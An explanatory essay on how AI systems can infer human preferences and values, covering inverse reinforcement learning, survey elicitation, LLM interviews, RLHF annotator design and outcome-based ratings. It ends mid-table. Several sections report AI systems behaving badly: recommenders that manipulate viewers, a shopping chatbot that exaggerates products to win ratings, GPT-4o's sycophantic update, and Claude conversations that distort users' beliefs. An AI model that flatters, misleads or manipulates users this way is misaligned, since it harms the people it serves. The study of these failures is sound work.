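Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to choices people make actively than to defaults they accept. One company told new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its savings plan, and about 95% made a decision. Participation was higher than when employees had to opt in and lower than when they had to opt out, though somewhat closer to the latter. Beshears and colleagues would also give more weight to the choices of people with experience. But it is hard to get experience with a decision like how much to save for retirement, because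 people find out the result only once, when it is too late to choose again.

They also argue that economists should take self-reports into account. A researcher can ask a diner at any time how many courses she plans to eat, but can observe her choice only at the restaurant. Reports can also help identify which choices to trust. People who chose index funds with low fees were more confident in their choice than people who chose funds with high fees. The funds hold nearly the same shares, so choosing one with higher fees was a mistake, and less confident people made it more often.

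### Inferring goals from behaviour

AI researchers have developed a method similar to revealed preference, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies the reward and the system learns how to obtain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that inferring a reward can be more useful than imitation when a system has to outperform people or work in a new environment. For example, a car that only copies a driver's movements may fail on an unfamiliar road, but a car that has inferred that she wants to arrive quickly without hitting anyone can use those goals to plan.

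To infer a reward, the system must assume something about how well people pursue their goals. Early methods assumed that people choose the best action. Many later ones assume noisy rationality, meaning that people sometimes choose badly but are less likely to make worse mistakes. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this gives the same formula as Bradley and Terry's.

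The assumption of noisy rationality works poorly when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose a woman passes a bakery on her way home and buys a pastry four evenings out of five, although she regrets it every time. A system that makes this assumption would infer that she values the pastry about 1.4 units more than walking past, since the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. Watching her for another year would only make the system more certain. Researchers have built systems that allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the biases and the goals together, but someone has to decide which biases to include.

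Companies that learn from what people click or watch face this problem in practice. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) recounts that Netflix first relied on viewers' ratings but later found their behaviour more useful for its business. The paper also describes an experiment in which people clicked more because they had trouble finding what they were looking for. A system that treated those clicks as a sign of satisfaction would learn to make things harder to find.

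Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a system that recommended one of 1,000 videos each day. Whether a viewer finished the video depended equally on how well it matched her preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, worked on her. A system with information about both that chose the video she was most likely to finish got her to finish about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% for one that chose the video she would like best. But viewers lost about 2.4 points on average with the first system and gained about 3 with the second, where zero is the value of doing something else instead. The simulation shows how a system can get better at predicting and influencing behaviour while making people worse off, but its numbers depend on formulas the researchers made up, so they don't measure how much real viewers lose.

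### One behaviour, opposite goals

A more ambitious system might infer people's biases from their behaviour, without anyone specifying the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, even with unlimited observations.

They describe a person in three parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation according to how well it serves what she wants. Her planner, p, is the process that turns those wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. The planner takes the reward function and produces the policy:

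p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the human's policy π perfectly, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching. The observer then has to infer the reward function R from π.

A woman buys fruit instead of crisps from a vending machine. Perhaps fruit has a reward of 1 for her, crisps have a reward of −1, and her planner picks the option with the highest reward, so she is good at getting what she wants. But she would also buy fruit if the rewards were swapped and her planner picked the option with the lowest reward. In that case she would want crisps and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

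The same reversal works for any planner, however complicated. Define the reversed planner, −p, as one that treats every reward as its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R)

Now give the reversed planner the reversed rewards:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The minus signs cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. This holds whether the original planner is fully rational or has every human bias. More observations can't distinguish the two explanations, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

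Other explanations also fit her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| What she seems to want | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| The opposite | By the same process in reverse |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed set of responses, whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

One explanation of a person's behavior is that she wants to do exactly what she does. This resembles a strict version of revealed preference, and it implies that she can never make a mistake.

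When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. Reversing the planner and the rewards adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original, and scientists can't use Occam's razor to choose between them.

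Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to be enough to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The explanation that she wants to do whatever she does needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is about as short as possible.

A realistic account of her values and biases would probably be longer. It might have to specify how much seeing an irrelevant number raises the price she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. It would also have to specify which of her choices count as mistakes, which people don't always agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, because nobody has one to measure. The comparison of lengths also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a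 language in which the true explanation is a single character. But the problem of opposite goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Few people who saw the woman buy fruit would think she was trying to get crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and point out that people constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

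One such assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the possibility that the woman wants crisps but always buys fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that first assumes noisy rationality, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit someone with systematic biases. They call it a promising first attempt. Gorman and Armstrong suggest more specific assumptions, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. They doubt that anyone could list them all.

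An observer who assumes that people are fairly competent still can't tell whether the woman at the bakery is getting what she wants or giving in to temptation, because a fairly competent person could be doing either. To decide, the observer also needs an assumption about how often people give in, and reasonable people disagree about that.

Another proposal is to explain biases as sensible ways of using limited time and mental effort, at least in the environments where humans evolved. This could help predict how people's actions depart from their goals. But Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, when in fact people's goals differ from that.

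An observer might instead look for evidence about how someone makes a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program with clearly labelled parts, a programmer could check whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But because she is human, a neuroscientist would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards.

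Asking Alice what she wants can help a great deal, but it doesn't solve the mathematical problem, because her answers are also behaviour. If her policy includes everything she would do, it includes everything she would say, so a reversed Alice who wanted to lose money would still say that she wanted to win it.

Alice's answer is therefore evidence only if we assume something about how her words depend on what she wants. Most people assume that others usually try to answer truthfully when they have no reason not to. That is more plausible than assuming she always says the opposite of what she wants, but she may still be embarrassed or mistaken about herself. An assumption about how someone's reports or choices depart from what they value is called an error model. Noisy rationality is an error model for choices, and a developer who takes every rating at face value is using one for reports.

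### Predicting choices from words and from choices

A 2026 experiment directly compared how much an AI system could learn from people's choices and from their written instructions. Nearly 270 people made 13 choices between lotteries with different prizes and odds. They also wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to predict their choices between other lotteries:

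| What Claude knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude had written from those choices | 73% |

The three-point advantage for choices was statistically clear but small. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of the participants and instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for the rest. Collecting choices needn't take long, because two could predict as well on average as the instructions, as long as the researchers left out questions with an easy answer.

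The researchers attribute the gap to people's trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions closed most of it, so text could convey the information that people had left out. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. But when the team repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that model's descriptions predicted choices no better than people's instructions.

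Choices had a larger advantage over instructions for people whose choices didn't fit the standard economic theory of risk. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of what they were in the first, so under the theory her preference should stay the same. Among people who showed no such patterns, choices had no significant advantage over instructions. The researchers suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

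But the test favours choices, because it rewards predicting more choices of the same sort. Suppose a woman wants the highest average winnings and says so in her instructions, but keeps choosing a sure payment instead. Her earlier choices would help Claude predict that she will take the sure payment again. If Claude followed her instructions, it would pick the lottery with the higher average, and the researchers would mark the prediction wrong. Repeated mistakes like hers could also explain why choices did best for people who departed from the standard theory, though those people's preferences may instead have been more complicated.

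The researchers acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to the present. They could have shown participants the conflicting predictions and asked which decision they would stand by, but that test would have favoured reports.

Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. Among those for whom one of the two AI systems was more accurate, only 56% picked that system when they had to choose one to make decisions for them. That isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

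### How much a report is worth

An observer can combine words and choices using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose a woman snacks every evening, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that she values her health enough that she would stand by a decision to stop. Perhaps she snacks mainly because her flatmate leaves biscuits on the table, so she would be equally likely to do it whether or not she valued her health. Watching her snack then leaves the probability at 0.5, however many evenings the observer watches.

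Now she says, "I want to stop." Suppose that she would say this with probability 0.9 if she values her health and 0.3 if she doesn't. The probability that she values her health becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

In this case, one sentence is more informative than months of watching her snack. But suppose her family disapproves of snacking, and she would probably tell them that she wanted to stop even if she didn't care about her health. If social pressure raises the 0.3 to 0.8, the result is:

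(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Her statement is the same, but it now provides almost no evidence. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to be under pressure or not, the 0.3 becomes 0.55 and the answer is 0.62.

The observer's assumption about snacking matters too. People who value their health may snack less often, say with probability 0.6 on a given evening, compared with 0.9 for people who don't. If the observer sees her snack once and hears her say that she wants to stop, the probability that she values her health depends on both assumptions:

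| Assumption about snacking | No social pressure | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both cases | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 if she values her health, 0.9 if she doesn't | 0.67 | 0.43 |

An observer who sees the same snack and hears the same sentence can therefore become more or less confident that she values her health. These calculations also assume that, given her values, snacking doesn't affect what she says. If she mainly says she wants to stop when she feels guilty after a snack, the observer would need a different model.

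Repeated statements can mislead for a similar reason. If she says on ten occasions that she wants to stop, and the observer treats each statement as independent evidence, the probability under social pressure rises from 0.53 to 0.76. But if her mother asks her every Sunday and she always gives the answer her mother wants to hear, the ten statements may provide little more evidence than one.

Some choices are much more informative than snacking. Beshears and colleagues mention a business that lets people sign contracts under which they lose money if they break a commitment. If 20% of people who value their health would sign one to stop snacking, but only 2% of those who don't, then seeing someone sign would raise the probability that they value their health from 0.5 to 0.91. Beshears and colleagues also cite a survey of American smokers in which 70% said they wanted to quit and 41% had stopped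 for at least a day in the past year while trying to quit. An observer who only counted cigarettes over the year could easily miss those attempts, which support what many of the smokers said.

An observer can't calculate the probabilities in an error model from the woman's snacks and statements alone. To estimate the effect of social pressure, the observer could compare what people tell their families with what they write anonymously. If far fewer people say anonymously that they want to stop, pressure probably affects what they tell their families. But the observer still has to assume that the anonymous answers are closer to the truth.

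## Methods of asking and how much they help

An observer who distrusts what people say can correct for it afterwards, as in the snacking example, or ask in a way that gets better answers. Economists have worked on better ways of asking for decades, partly because people tend to say they would pay more for something when they don't actually have to pay.

### Making the answer cost something

People often say they would pay more for something than they pay when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to collect both hypothetical and real values, and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35. At that ratio, someone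 who would really pay $20 for a concert ticket would say $27. The bias is usually modest, but a few studies found very large ratios, which raised the average to about 2.6.

An easy remedy is to tell people about the bias before asking them. This worked well in some early experiments, but later results were mixed. A stronger remedy is to make people act on their answers, as Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the selling version of this procedure, with a roulette wheel setting the offer for a bet.

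In the buying version, a woman names the most she would pay for a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely:

| Figure she names | What goes wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | She misses the mug at prices between $4 and $6, when it would have been a bargain | $1.60 |
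| $6 | Nothing | $1.80 |
| $8 | She has to buy at prices between $6 and $8, more than the mug is worth to her | $1.60 |

Her figure determines whether she buys, but not the price she pays. She therefore can't get a better deal by naming a low figure, as she might when haggling, and her best answer is the truth, whatever the range of prices.

The incentive to avoid small errors is weak, though. If she named $7, she would lose only 5 cents on average. Many people also misunderstand the procedure. When Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave people a card they could exchange for exactly $2 and asked for their lowest selling price, most named a different price on their first try. And the procedure can't give people a settled value if they don't have one. Preference reversals persisted even when Lichtenstein and Slovic used it.

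### Prices for things nobody sells

Researchers can't sell people a clean coastline to see what they would pay for it, so economists often estimate its value to the public with a survey method called contingent valuation. They describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a certain cost in tax. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the state commissioned such a survey. The responses implied that American households would together pay about $2.8 billion to prevent a similar spill.

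Exxon funded research by critics of the method, including studies of whether people's answers depend on how much of the good they would get. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

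If those answers were prices, a bird would be worth about 4 cents to one group and less than a twentieth of a cent to another. Kahneman thought that people in such surveys expressed how they felt about a cause, perhaps picturing a single bird covered in oil, and that the number of birds hardly affected the feeling. Their answers would still be evidence that they cared about the birds, but a court could not use them to calculate damages.

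Defenders replied that the survey was a poor test because it had also described the three losses as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, so all of them may have sounded small. Richard Carson, who led the Alaska survey, reviewed other studies in the 1990s and found that in most of them people offered significantly more for the larger amount. In 1993, a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point, but only if people's answers varied enough with the size of the damage.

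Economists still dispute how much answers should change with quantity. Suppose someone would pay $10 to clean up one lake, and another $10 to clean up a second lake once the first is clean. She should then be willing to pay about $20 for both. If she offers $12 for both, she has responded to quantity, but by much less than her other answers imply. Critics such as the economist Jerry Hausman want surveys to pass this stricter test. Defenders point out that people can reasonably care less about each additional lake, so the second $10 must be what she would pay once the first lake is already clean.

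Discrete choice experiments avoid asking for a price at all. People choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, one of which is the cost, and the researcher works out how much weight each feature must have had. Keswani and colleagues' choices between kidney patients had the same structure, without the cost. For the woman comparing apartments, the result might be:

score = 1.2 × rooms − 0.05 × minutes of commuting − 0.005 × monthly rent in dollars

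A one-minute shorter commute is worth 0.05/0.005, or $10 a month, and an extra room is worth 1.2/0.005, or $240 a month. The apartment that is 20 minutes closer gains 1.0 from the shorter commute and loses 1.2 from the missing room. At equal rent, the larger apartment is ahead by 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 55% chance that she picks it.

Because the cost is one feature among several, people don't have to invent a dollar figure, which was the step that caused the error with the long shots. They also see the quantities change from one question to the next, which makes them more likely to respond to quantity, although some may do so only because they notice the changes. The choices are usually hypothetical, and the formula assumes that people trade every feature against every other. If someone refuses to consider any home without a lift, the formula will give lifts a large weight,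 but no weight describes her rule correctly.

### Interviews by language models

People in the lottery experiment seemed to have trouble putting their preferences into written instructions. An interviewer might help by asking about what they left out.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4 to interview people. They recruited 388 participants across three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For up to five minutes, some participants answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples GPT-4 generated, such as an article on yoga and mental health. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and for the article topic, other groups labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then estimated how each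 person would judge new cases.

Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph on all three topics. Across all interview types, GPT-4's estimates were better after an interview than after the paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. The advantage over other methods was statistically significant for some comparisons about articles and email addresses, but for none about stealing bread, the only moral topic. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

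One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" when he saw it. He seems to have stated the rule without thinking of universities. Showing people concrete examples can reveal this kind of mistake, which neither honesty nor a financial incentive would have prevented.

Later researchers tried longer interviews. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and Bernstein, 2024) describes a study in which an AI system interviewed more than 1,000 Americans aloud for two hours each. A language model used each transcript to answer questions as that person would, and the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes,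 the model matched participants' answers 85% as often as participants repeated their own. If someone repeated 80% of her answers after two weeks, a model at that level would match 68% of them.

That figure doesn't show how much the interview contributed, because a model can get many survey answers right by guessing what most people think. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, checked for this. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten core questions and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses:

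| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The interview made no measurable difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. To find out why, the team had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the transcripts. For 85% of GPT-5's 453 errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, Claude found nothing in the interview that separated the participant's choice from the alternatives. When Claude read the transcripts without knowing anyone's answers, it found relevant material about half the time. In those cases, the material favoured the participant's actual choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched that choice 48% of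 the time.

People had mostly described themselves in general terms. Someone who says that loyalty matters to her hasn't said whether she would report a friend who stole from their employer, since loyalty could be a reason for either choice. The follow-up questions did help GPT-5 guess people's self-reported personality types, raising its accuracy from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but seldom how a person would decide a particular case.

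However, the participants answered each dilemma only once. If many of their answers would have changed a week later, no interview could have predicted them well. The sample was also small, and no human checked the AI model's reading of the transcripts.

It is also unclear whether adaptive questions work better than a fixed list. For the 26 participants who answered both kinds of follow-up, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), a preregistered study of consumers, likewise found no evidence that adaptive interviews predicted people's ratings or rankings of marketing claims better than static ones. People do seem to like being interviewed this way. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to a machine rated it polite, clear and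 impartial. Liking the interviewer may persuade more of them to finish, but it isn't evidence that their answers are accurate.

A system could also infer people's values from ordinary chats instead of interviewing them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), the values a language model inferred this way correlated at about 0.58 with people's answers to a standard questionnaire. When participants compared the model's chart of their values with the questionnaire's, without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's represented them better. The model did worst on values that had never come up in conversation.

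### Conversations that move the answer

An interviewer chooses which considerations to raise, and this could change the preferences it is trying to record. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing how people judged the test cases after an interview with how they judged them after writing a paragraph, and saw no difference. But they had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, so they could have missed a small effect.

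*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) did find an effect among 200 American adults. Participants advised strangers on real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each. Some discussed the second dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The control group read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

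People who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones. They differed from the control group by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. These chatbots were helping people think through a problem, so an interviewer that only asks questions might have less influence. Still, a developer who measured people's values right after one of these conversations would have recorded a mostly temporary shift.

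### Fitting the annotator to the algorithm

Every algorithm that learns from comparisons assumes something about how people make them. If the assumption is wrong, developers can change the algorithm to fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried changing how people answer so that they fit the algorithm's assumption better.

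Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In one clip it drives two moves closer, and in the other it drives two moves away and picks up a coin:

| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible final score | Points given up by bad decisions |
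|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | 45 | 0 |
| Two moves away, with a coin | −1 | 42 | 3 |

Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with more points, which here is the detour. People might instead prefer the clip with better decisions, meaning those that give up fewer points. Researchers call the points given up "regret". They would then reject the coin, and an algorithm that assumes people count points might infer that they dislike coins.

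The team tried to move people towards one standard or the other by showing each clip's points or regret on the screen, teaching people to calculate one of them, or changing the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Intended standard | People, with and without it | Answers moved towards the standard | Algorithm learned a better reward |
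|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Points | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the figure | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
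| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Developers couldn't normally show the figures, because calculating them requires the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. Training and new questions are practical, but the groups were tiny, and the last column comes from the team's reading of graphs, without a statistical test. Wording can also have unplanned effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" moved them towards the regret standard, but not significantly towards the one the team intended.

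One objection is that this changes people to fit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn what they want into an answer, not what they want. That is convincing for the game, where the team had taught participants what each coin and move was worth. The algorithm therefore had a known reward to recover, and the participants' own values were not involved.

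With a real annotator, nobody knows the reward in advance, and it is harder to separate what she wants from how she expresses it. If a developer trains her to judge a chatbot's replies only by how the user will feel on reading them, her answers may become more consistent and easier to learn from. But if she had been marking down flattery because it does people no good later, her answers will no longer reflect that concern.

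The objection has less force when the question is more specific. Someone who says which path has better immediate outcomes has answered that question honestly, and her answer misleads only if a developer treats it as her whole preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. A winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, yet buying a ticket is usually a bad decision, and an algorithm could learn more from both judgments than from either alone.

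In this game, changing the algorithm might also have been easier than training people. People who had learned to count points in one game still fitted that standard less well in another game than untrained people fitted regret. The choice between the two standards matters less for most chatbot training today, because people compare single replies, for which the standards hardly differ.

### Repeats, rewording and ties

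Other methods leave the question alone and test the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such tests into preference datasets, since each can expose a different problem:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question in a later session | The person has no opinion |
| Ask it in different words | The person forms the preference from the wording |
| Swap the order of the answers | The person is picking by position |
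| Ask several questions about one value | The person has no coherent view of it, or reads the questions differently |

They would exclude or give less weight to answers that look like non-attitudes, and would improve the question where people seem to be constructing a preference. They concede that testing every item would be expensive, but think even 100 repeated comparisons could help show whether a 75% majority reflects firm preferences or includes many random answers.

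Developers can also let annotators say that they have no preference. In a small study in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), 15 people each compared ten pairs of replies. In each pair, a large model wrote all of one reply, and a tiny model wrote the first eight words of the other. People preferred the reply the tiny model began in 28% of comparisons and the large model's in 22.7%, and called the other 49.3% ties. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random when they saw a tie, about half of the 150 recorded preferences would have been meaningless.

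Annotators can be expected to mark many ties when the replies are very similar. But a tie can also mean that both replies are bad, that each is better in a different way, or that the annotator wants to move on. Developers would need to treat these cases differently, so separate options for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't decide" would be more informative, although annotators could still choose the last one to save effort.

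### Asking again once the outcome is known

A person can accurately report a clear preference that rests on a wrong prediction. For example, a shopper may be delighted with a chatbot that tells her a cheap television has the resolution she needs, then discover when it arrives that it doesn't. If developers train the chatbot on the rating she gave at the end of the chat, it learns to raise customers' expectations even when the products won't meet them.

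Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones could be unethical, so they simulate the outcomes. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user would probably do and what would follow, and then a judge rates the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating.

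The team trained one version of a small chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings after the simulated outcome. A language model stood in for the human judge during training. They then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who had to shop for an item with a required feature. Participants rated the chatbot when they had decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again:

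| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an item without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For an item with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such item divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest cost $400 scored 0.8. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one left the average shopper worse off than buying nothing. For that chatbot, the immediate ratings had no significant correlation with the benefit.

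Shopping suits this method unusually well because the team told participants what they needed, and it is easy to check whether a television has the feature. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a simulation of those years would be largely guesswork. She may also later rate good advice poorly because of bad luck, for example if she takes a sensible job and the company collapses. Averaging over many users would remove much of that error, but not a shared tendency to judge advice by how things happened to turn out.

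### An honest answer to the wrong question

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that helps patients manage their illness, and it asks patients which of two replies they find more comforting. Their answers don't show which reply would get more of them to take their medicine. This is true even if the patients answer honestly, have no trouble deciding, give the same answers a month later, and would pay to get the reply they chose. It is also true if their answers stay the same when the hospital changes the order of the replies or rewords the question, as long as the question is still about comfort.

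Consistency checks also miss annotators who apply their own meaning of "helpful" every time. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the question, and testing whether groups of people use its words differently. Those methods can reveal that annotators misunderstood what the developers meant, but they may not reveal that the developers asked about the wrong thing, because annotators can understand such a question perfectly.

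Incentives don't help distinguish what people want from what they value either. Under Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure, a smoker's best strategy is to name what a cigarette is worth to her at that moment. If she names $2, the researcher learns how much she wants the cigarette, but would have to ask a different question to learn whether she values smoking.

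## Approval, preference and value

After an argument with her sister, a woman asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. It replies that she did nothing wrong and that her sister sounds toxic. She feels better and clicks the thumbs-up. Suppose she means it, would click it again next week, and is right about how the reply made her feel. Her report is stable, sincere and accurate, but it may still be a poor guide to what she values. Other questions about the same reply could get different honest answers:

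| Question | Her answer | What she is reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Do you like this reply? | Yes | Approval in the moment |
| Do you generally prefer a chatbot that takes your side? | Yes, and she has preferred it for months | A settled preference |
| Are you glad that you prefer it? | No, she wishes she were better at taking criticism | A preference about her own preferences |
| What would you want if you knew everything relevant? | She can't say, because she doesn't know that her sister has just lost her job | At best, a guess |

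A settled preference needn't be a value. Someone can prefer window seats for thirty years without caring whether she keeps the preference. A value is something a person would stand by on reflection. It therefore seems closer to how she feels about her own preferences, or to what she would want if she knew more, though either of these can also differ from what she values.

### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

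In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this and its other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

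Suppose, for example, that the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the reward from clicks puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and clicks have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points:

(0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4

If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2:

(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2

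Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and measures such as their clicks and how much they used it suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

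It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the clicks, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no rating figures and didn't report whether users who liked the update later changed their minds. The episode therefore shows that users' approval differed from the company's judgment, but not necessarily from the users' own later judgment.

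### How users rate conversations they may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a group led by a team at Anthropic, looked for signs of regret in about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgments or actions less true to their own values.

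Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the team measured whether a conversation could have such an effect. A language model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | Typical pattern |
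|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a user's theory that people are conspiring against him |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a partner toxic and tells the user to leave |
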